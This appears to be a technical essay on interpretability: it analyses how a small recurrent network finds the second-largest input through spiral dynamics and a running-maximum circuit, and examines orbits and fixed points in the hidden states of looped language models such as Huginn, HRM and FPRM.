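Keane first set all but the two largest inputs to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100 per cent and made some oscillating groups of neurons easier to see. In the later component analysis, the hidden state follows a spiral, and the readout converts its phase (the angle around the centre) into a position.

An angle can store a position because an input that arrives earlier has more time to turn. Suppose the state turns by 30 degrees per step. An input at position 3, with six steps left, turns by 180 degrees, while an input at position 7, with two steps left, turns by 60. The readout then only needs to distinguish these angles. As an earlier section showed, smooth trajectories often trace similar curves anyway, so the link between phase and output is better evidence of this mechanism than the spiral's shape.

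Keane then compared runs in which the largest number comes first with runs in which the second largest does. The main spiral has the same shape in both. The final states differ by an offset about a quarter as large as the spiral, which depends on the position m of the largest number and the position s of the second largest:

offset(m, s) = f(m) − f(s)

The main finding is that each position contributes separately. The sign change when m and s swap is not very informative, because swapping two states always reverses the difference between them.

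The offset selects one of the two positions. In an invented example, the shared part of the state gives position 3 an output of 5.0 and position 7 an output of 5.2. If the largest number is at position 3, the offset lowers that position's output to 4.5 and raises position 7's to 5.7, so the network's answer is 7. If the largest number is at position 7, the outputs are 5.5 and 4.7, so the answer is 3. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so an offset a quarter as large as the spiral has only about a sixteenth of its variance, but the correct answer still depends on the offset.

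### What the cosines show

The values of f also trace an approximate spiral, mostly in two dimensions. Its first PC has a cosine of 0.92 with the main spiral's PC2 (an angle of 23 degrees), and its second PC has a cosine of 0.67 with the main spiral's PC1 (48 degrees). The squares of the two cosines add up to 1.30, whereas the total for two random planes in the 16-dimensional space of units would average 0.25. The planes of the two spirals therefore overlap much more than they would by chance.

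The two planes differ, though. The main PC2 has a cosine of 0.92 with the offset's first PC, so its squared cosine with the offset's second PC can be at most 1 − 0.92², or 0.15. Adding 0.67² gives at most 0.60, so at least 40 per cent of the squared length of the offset's second PC lies outside the main plane. Keane's description of a shared low-dimensional subspace fits the offset's first PC well but its second only partly.

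The PCs also don't separate position from order. The offset's largest direction is nearly the main PC2, so a score on that axis combines both. A rise of 1 in the score may reflect a change in phase, in the order of the two numbers, or in both. No choice of axes within the shared plane would separate the two, but Keane did so by comparing matched runs.

Keane also found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two spirals, position by position, and concluded that they carry orthogonal information, but a low correlation doesn't imply this. For example, if the main curve is (2 cos θ, sin θ), where θ depends on the position, rotating it by 90 degrees and shrinking it to a quarter of its size gives (−0.25 sin θ, 0.5 cos θ). The small curve's first PC is the main curve's second PC, and vice versa. Matching coordinates have zero correlation over a full turn, yet both curves carry the same information,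 θ.

### Running maxima in individual neurons

The post starts from the weights instead. It first rescales the neurons, which is possible because ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. After the rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit, with almost no input from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

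h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

where the values on the right are those before the update. The identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

explains what they compute. Let a be the new input x and b the sum h₂ + h₄. Neuron 4 becomes max(x, b) − b, and neuron 2 becomes b, since b is never negative. Their new sum is therefore max(x, b). As both start at zero, the sum is always the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

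Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this circuit. Each has an input weight of about −1, and their updates are approximately

h₆(t+1) = ReLU(h₂ − x)

h₇(t+1) = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity with the second most recent input left out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. With exact weights, the inputs 2, 5, 3 and 1 give these values:

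| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the third most recent input is 5, the largest. Neuron 1 leaves out that input, so adding the latest input to the neuron's value gives 2 + 1 = 3, the second-largest number.

Another commenter in the *AlgZoo* discussion reached a compatible result from recorded activity. The signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest inputs so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived (R² = 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets). The circuit explains this dependence in neuron 6, for example, which receives the largest input unless that input was the most recent, in which case it receives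 the second largest.

But leave-one-out maxima can't solve the whole task. For the sequences (3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2, 0), leaving out each number in turn gives the maxima 2, 3, 3 and 3 in both cases, but the right answer is position 1 for the first sequence and position 2 for the second. These maxima identify the position of the largest number and the size of the second largest, so the network must get the position of the second largest from something else. The same commenter lists this as an unexplained part of the task.

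The post's circuit covers only five neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and Keane found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. The researchers built a network by hand that uses 22 neurons to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. However, they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it.

### What the components would hide

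PCA of neurons 2 and 4 over the four steps in the table gives a PC1 of about 0.87h₂ − 0.48h₄, which explains 93 per cent of the variance. When the running maximum rises from 2 to 5, the PC1 score increases by 1.3. At the next step the score increases by 4.1, although the maximum stays at 5 and only moves from neuron 4 to neuron 2. An analyst who saw only PC1 would place the more important event one step too late. Longer runs would give different loadings, but nothing in PCA favours the sum h₂ + h₄ as an axis.

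PC scores also hide which neurons are at zero. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and it sets neuron 4 to zero whenever the latest input is not a new maximum. A plot of two PC scores mixes all 16 neurons, so no particular place in it shows that neuron 4 is at zero.

Rescaling the neurons also changes the components and the distances between states, so the cosines (0.92 and 0.67) and the relative size of the offset hold only for Keane's scaling. The neuron circuit computes the same maxima at any scale.

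The component reading covers all 16 neurons at once, including the densely connected ones. It also addresses how the network stores a position, which the five-neuron circuit does not explain. The two readings may therefore describe different parts of one computation.

### Similar spirals, different dynamics

A later analysis by Keane looked at the update rule directly. If we know which neurons are active at each step, ReLU amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, with 1 for every active neuron and 0 for every inactive one. With the other inputs set to zero, each step after the second large number is then linear. If that number is at position 7, two steps remain, and the final state is

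h(10) = D₂ W D₁ W h(8)

The product D₂WD₁W is a single matrix that carries the state to the end of the run. Keane calculated such a matrix for every pair of positions and found its spectral radius, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues. Keane also multiplied each matrix by the readout and found the singular values of the result to see how many directions matter for the answer.

| Which number comes first | Spectral radius | Variance of the outputs |
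|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.76 to 1.05 | 94 to 98% from the top three singular values |
| Second largest | 1.37 to 2.91 | 87 to 93% from the top one |

The two ranges of spectral radius don't overlap. In one order, the strongest mode roughly keeps its size or shrinks, and in the other it grows. The main spirals have the same shape in both orders, so a plot of them would suggest a single mechanism. Rescaling the neurons leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so it doesn't affect the comparison of spectral radii.

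Each matrix covers all the remaining steps together, and the network applies it only once, so the figures do not mean that the network is unstable in the second order. If growth were equal at every step, a radius of 2.91 over five steps would be 1.24 per step.

The difference probably arises because the two orders leave different sets of neurons active, so the same W produces different dynamics. Keane noticed that the largest number sets a group of "comparator" neurons to zero when it comes second, but when it comes first, the pattern of zeros depends on the gap between the two numbers. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 in the table show the first effect, as they are at zero after every new maximum.

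### Predicting accuracy from the weights

For the Alignment Research Center, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by deduction from its weights, without generalising from sample runs. A version of the task with two numbers and two hidden units shows what this involves. The post gives handmade weights for which the hidden state ends as

(ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The readout subtracts one entry from the other, so the outputs for positions 0 and 1 are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The larger output always belongs to the smaller number, which is the second largest of the two. This proves, without running the network, that its accuracy is 100 per cent. For a trained network of the same size, a similar argument gives a predicted error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

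Estimating a larger network's accuracy from its weights requires approximations, so the method has to compete with sampling. Testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points and take roughly 29 million multiplications. An estimate deduced from the weights should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Because the network's accuracy is already known to be 95.3 per cent, the post proposes checking the method on many altered networks, made by adding noise to the weights. The researchers roughly matched sampling for a network with 32 parameters, and they would consider doing so for the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

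Neither reading meets the standard. The neuron circuit leaves out 11 neurons, and the post doesn't calculate how its approximation errors affect the answers. Keane's matrices describe runs with only two nonzero inputs, on which the network is always right, so they can't explain its 4.7 per cent error rate when the other eight numbers are present. A commenter in the *AlgZoo* discussion called the spiral analysis close, but asked Keane to deduce the correlations from the weights.

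The cosines fall short because they come from observed states. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the rule that a correlation between two neurons in 100 samples is no reason to assume they are correlated in general. Winer is concerned about rare failures that might never appear in a sample. The rule is stricter than the standards of most science, and Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The rule would also exclude the previous section's evidence from new runs and interventions, which is good evidence about ordinary inputs. The spiral can therefore accurately describe the network's usual states even though it fails this test.

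Later progress has mostly concerned untrained networks. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, use the name "matching sampling principle" for the general conjecture that some deductive method can always do at least as well as sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study wide feedforward networks with random weights and beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive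 director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include finding such explanations automatically.

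## Orbits in looped language models

In 2025, principal component plots of the language model Huginn showed the hidden states of some tokens moving in circles. The model's developers suggested that these orbits might help it with tasks such as arithmetic. Other researchers have since measured how common the orbits are and tested what similar motion does in smaller models.

### A model that repeats its layers

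An ordinary language model passes the state of each token through its layers once and then predicts the next token. A looped model sends the states through the same block of layers many times before each prediction, so it can do more computation without more weights. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that several groups have released such models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

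Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced, has 3.5 billion. Its first two layers turn the text into vectors e. A block R of four layers then updates the state s on every pass:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

The first state is random, and every pass receives e. After the last pass, two more layers turn the state into a prediction. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight. Each token's state has 5,280 numbers.

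The number of passes varied at random during training, with a mean of about 32. The training objective didn't explicitly require the state to settle, but the model had to predict well wherever the loop stopped, which probably made settling more likely.

For a given text, Huginn resembles a recurrent network with a constant input, except that at every pass each token's state also depends on the states of earlier tokens, which are still changing. A token's state may therefore move solely because an earlier token's state is moving.

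### Converging, circling and drifting tokens

Geiping and colleagues ran one PCA on the states of every token in a text at every pass. They then plotted selected tokens separately, using three plots to show the first six components in pairs. Many tokens moved to one point and stayed there. The token "3", in a maths question that begins with Claire making a 3 egg omelette, circled in all three plots. They often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks" too. The word "wrong" in another question drifted steadily in one direction, and they called such a token a "slider".

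They suggested that orbits could serve a purpose similar to that of the periodic patterns others had found in transformers trained on arithmetic, and that a slider could count the passes. In the paper's introduction, they less cautiously describe the model as rotating shapes for numerical computations.

The orbits are unlikely to be the phantom oscillations that PCA produces from smooth data. A random walk traces only a few half-cycles on its leading components, and the axes here were computed from many tokens at once. A slow spiral into a fixed point is harder to rule out by eye. If the radius of a rotation shrinks by 1 per cent on each pass, 28 per cent of it remains after 128 passes.

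Geiping and colleagues also found that the same patterns appeared from different random starting states. The orbits therefore don't depend on one particular starting state, but this doesn't show that they compute anything, since any orbit that attracts nearby states would reappear. Comparing the phase, which is the token's position on its orbit at a given pass, would be more informative. If the phase stored a number, it would have to be the same from every starting state, but different starting states usually lead to different phases on the same orbit.

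### Counting the orbits

A few selected tokens can't show how common orbits are. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They ran 128 passes and calculated the cosine similarity between each token's state after every pass and its final state. This uses all 5,280 coordinates, so it doesn't depend on a choice of components. Their algorithm gives each token the first label that fits:

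1. **Fixed point:** the similarity is at least 0.95 on at least 90 per cent of the passes.
2. **Orbit:** after subtracting a straight-line trend, the strongest frequency in the similarities has a swing of at least 0.05 from peak to trough and completes at least two cycles.
3. **Slider:** the trend line rises by more than 0.05 over the run.
4. **Unknown:** anything else.

The results for Huginn depended on the system prompt, the text that comes before the question:

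| System prompt | Tokens not at a fixed point | Tokens in orbit | Questions with at least one token not at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Short maths prompt | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Long prompt from the original orbit plots | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |

The long prompt describes Huginn as a careful, deliberate assistant. Non-fixed-point behaviour was about seven times as common with this prompt as with none, but affected only one token in 700. Padding of the same length had a much smaller effect, so the content of the prompt matters too. Of the 1,319 questions in the test set, 2.81 per cent is about 37. The behaviour was rarer still in a Llama model whose middle layers other researchers had converted into a loop, where it affected a single question across all four prompts.

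Orbits were also rare in a separate count. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) measured how far token trajectories wind round, and found that only two of 2,585 trajectories in Huginn (0.08 per cent) made more than one full turn. Rates of 0.02 and 0.14 per cent would give about 0.5 and 3.6 such trajectories, so this sample is too small to favour either rate.

### How large an orbit has to be

Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages vary significantly with the thresholds, which they set by hand to make the labels match what they saw in the trajectories. With other thresholds, orbits and sliders remained rare and the long prompt still made them more common.

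The geometry of the first rule shows what the count can miss. A similarity of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees. Suppose a state circles at a radius r around a centre at a distance D from the origin, in a plane at right angles to the line from the origin to the centre. The similarity between opposite points of the circle is

(D² − r²) / (D² + r²)

This stays above 0.95 when r is less than about 0.16D. The algorithm would label a token with such a small orbit a fixed point, even if it kept orbiting forever. A component plot subtracts the mean, so the same orbit could look large and clear. The figures of 0.02 and 0.14 per cent are therefore frequencies of large orbits and drifts, and small orbits could be more common.

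Measurements of the change from one pass to the next limit how common orbits can be. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured the change in Huginn's keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which earlier tokens to read. The relative change between passes fell from 0.54 to 0.014. If all of the remaining change came from a ten-pass orbit, its radius would be only about 2 per cent of the key's length. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, count a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent per pass for the rest of the run. By this measure too, Huginn's states approach fixed points, but tokens converge at different times, and later tokens sometimes converge before earlier ones. This test would detect a small, fast orbit that the cosine rule misses, but it could miss a large, slow one.

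*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured whether the loop shrinks or amplifies small disturbances. They shrank in Huginn, with a ratio of 0.892, and grew in the other models tested. The paper concludes that Huginn learned a contraction. But an update that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point and no orbits. If some tokens keep circling, then the ratio can only describe typical states.

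The second rule can also produce false positives. The algorithm removes the trend before looking for a frequency, so it would label a helix an orbit even though the state never returns to an earlier position. For a closed orbit, the similarity to the final state should return to nearly 1 on every turn if the passes sample the orbit finely enough, but the algorithm doesn't check this.

### A cycle made by the layers

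Looped models can also produce a loop in a component plot when every token has settled. The block contains several layers, and the state after one layer usually differs from the state after the next. Suppose the state is a single number, the first layer changes x to 0.5x + 4, and the second subtracts 3. Starting from 10, the states are

| Pass | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
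| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 5 | 2 |

Each column settles, but a plot of the states after every layer would keep jumping between 5 and 2. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if the whole block maps a state X to itself, then the state after the first layer is a fixed point of the same layers applied in an order that starts from the second and ends with the first. The same holds for the state after each later layer, with the order shifted to match. With more than two layers, joining these points in order usually gives a closed loop. In component plots of the converted Llama model, the loops from successive passes lie on top of each other.

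This cycle takes exactly one pass. Geiping and colleagues recorded the state only once per pass, so their orbits must have another cause. When a plot of every layer shows a loop, the simplest check is to record the state once per pass, because a cycle made by the layers then shrinks to a point.

When Blayney and colleagues plotted every layer for one of the original orbit examples, the state circled at the intermediate layers too, so small loops within each pass combined with a larger one across passes. Across all the questions, tokens with an orbit at one layer often had a fixed point at another. This is odd because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. Either the motion at one layer falls below the threshold, or the motion reaches the token through attention to earlier tokens.

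Whether a looped model settles depends partly on its design. Ouro, which was trained with only four passes and does not inject the input again on later passes, kept drifting for 128 passes. Untrained 12-layer networks settled only with input injection, and those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps did not settle even then. Some untrained 16-layer networks with input injection oscillated instead of settling, which shows that oscillation can appear before training. These 16-layer networks used the normalisation of the converted Llama model, not Huginn's.

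### Scaling an oscillating mode

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested what oscillations do in two much smaller looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 27 million parameters) and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM, 7 million). For each puzzle, they searched for a fixed point that gives the correct solution, computed the Jacobian there, and kept the cases in which the slowest mode oscillates. In FPRM this mode typically turns by 179.7 degrees per step, so the state flips from one side of the fixed point to the other. In HRM it turns by 3.9 degrees per step, so the state spirals slowly, taking about 92 steps per turn.

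They split the state's displacement from the fixed point into a coordinate u along the oscillating mode and a remainder e. Close to the fixed point, these follow

u(t+1) = S u(t)

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t)

The mode evolves on its own, but it also pushes the rest of the state through B. If the mode fades more slowly than everything in A, the remainder eventually fades at the mode's rate. For example, let S = −0.9, A = 0.5 and B = 1, with e starting at 1:

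| Starting value of u | Steps until e stays below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 56 |
| 0 | 10 |

Halving u saves only seven steps because the oscillation still fades at the same rate. Removing u lets the rest settle at its own, faster rate.

Park and Rusch made the same three changes in the trained models. Once the state was close to the fixed point, they multiplied u by 1, 1/2 or 0, left e alone, and let the original network continue. They used the Jacobian to predict how the rest of the state would respond and how many steps removing the mode would save, without any fitting to the later states. The predictions closely matched the results in both models. They also report that removing the mode preserved the answer in FPRM. In a related analysis, factoring out the mode's contribution reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in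 HRM.

Any smooth network follows its Jacobian near enough to a fixed point, so some agreement was expected. The more useful finding is that the mode still delays settling after it no longer affects the answer. Park and Rusch selected cases in which the slowest mode oscillates, so the experiment doesn't show how often oscillation causes slow settling.

In a separate experiment on FPRM, they suppressed the oscillation by estimating the flip direction from recent updates and halving the part of every later update that lay along it. Starting before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, while starting afterwards changed nothing. Removing the same amount of update energy along a direction without oscillation reduced accuracy by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

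Halving the update is a strong intervention because it almost eliminates the flip in one step. With an eigenvalue of −0.98, an ordinary step changes the displacement from the fixed point by −1.98 times its size, which carries the state to the other side. Half of that step leaves the state at only 1 per cent of its original distance. The evidence of harm is also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the control's interval of 0 to 2.8. The oscillation probably helps the model find the solution, but by how much is uncertain.

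Park and Rusch also built QRR, a network in which one kind of rotation can turn each token's state through any angle without changing the readout's answer. The state can keep rotating after the answer has settled, and QRR still solved 97.9 per cent of a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles. A component plot of QRR could therefore show an orbit that, by design, has no effect on the output.

### What the orbits might do in Huginn

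None of these interventions involved Huginn. HRM and FPRM are puzzle solvers less than a hundredth of its size, and the oscillations that Park and Rusch removed were shrinking as the state approached a known correct solution. Huginn's orbits may not shrink at all, and a token whose state keeps circling has no nearby fixed point to settle at. The experiments show that an oscillation can be useful early in a computation and useless later, but they don't show whether the orbit of the "3" in the omelette question is useful.

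Other evidence suggests Huginn rarely depends on the path its states take. Normally, a token on its tenth pass attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on their tenth pass. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which later tokens could attend only to those from the earlier tokens' final pass. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, but Ouro's collapsed. Later tokens in Huginn therefore seem to depend mainly on the endpoints of earlier trajectories. But if orbits matter in only 1 or 2 per cent of questions, an average over the whole test set could hide their effect.

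Large orbits are also too rare to be a likely general method for arithmetic. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn's loop and found little evidence of it. Huginn solved up to 38 per cent of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but with the long prompt, fewer than 3 per cent of the questions contained any token that failed to settle. The 3 per cent figure covers only tokens in the question, so Huginn could still use orbits while writing an answer.

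Useful information can also stay constant while the state moves. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gave Huginn a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" was readable from the state by the second or third pass and stayed readable through the last of the 16 passes. A component plot would show the state moving over those passes, but not that the answer was already readable.

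Models that perform equally well may differ in whether they have orbits. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained networks with the same design and objective to the same accuracy from different initial weights. Their long-run behaviour fell into distinct types. In one type, a pair of complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian grew past 1 in magnitude, so the fixed point became unstable and the state kept moving within a limited region. Geiping and colleagues trained only one model at Huginn's scale, so a second training run might produce an equally capable model without orbits.

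Intervening on the existing model would take less work. An analyst could take the 37 or so questions with unsettled tokens, move each orbiting token to the opposite side of its orbit, and see whether the answer changes. Repeating the run with earlier tokens held fixed would show whether the orbit arises at that token or comes from earlier tokens through attention.
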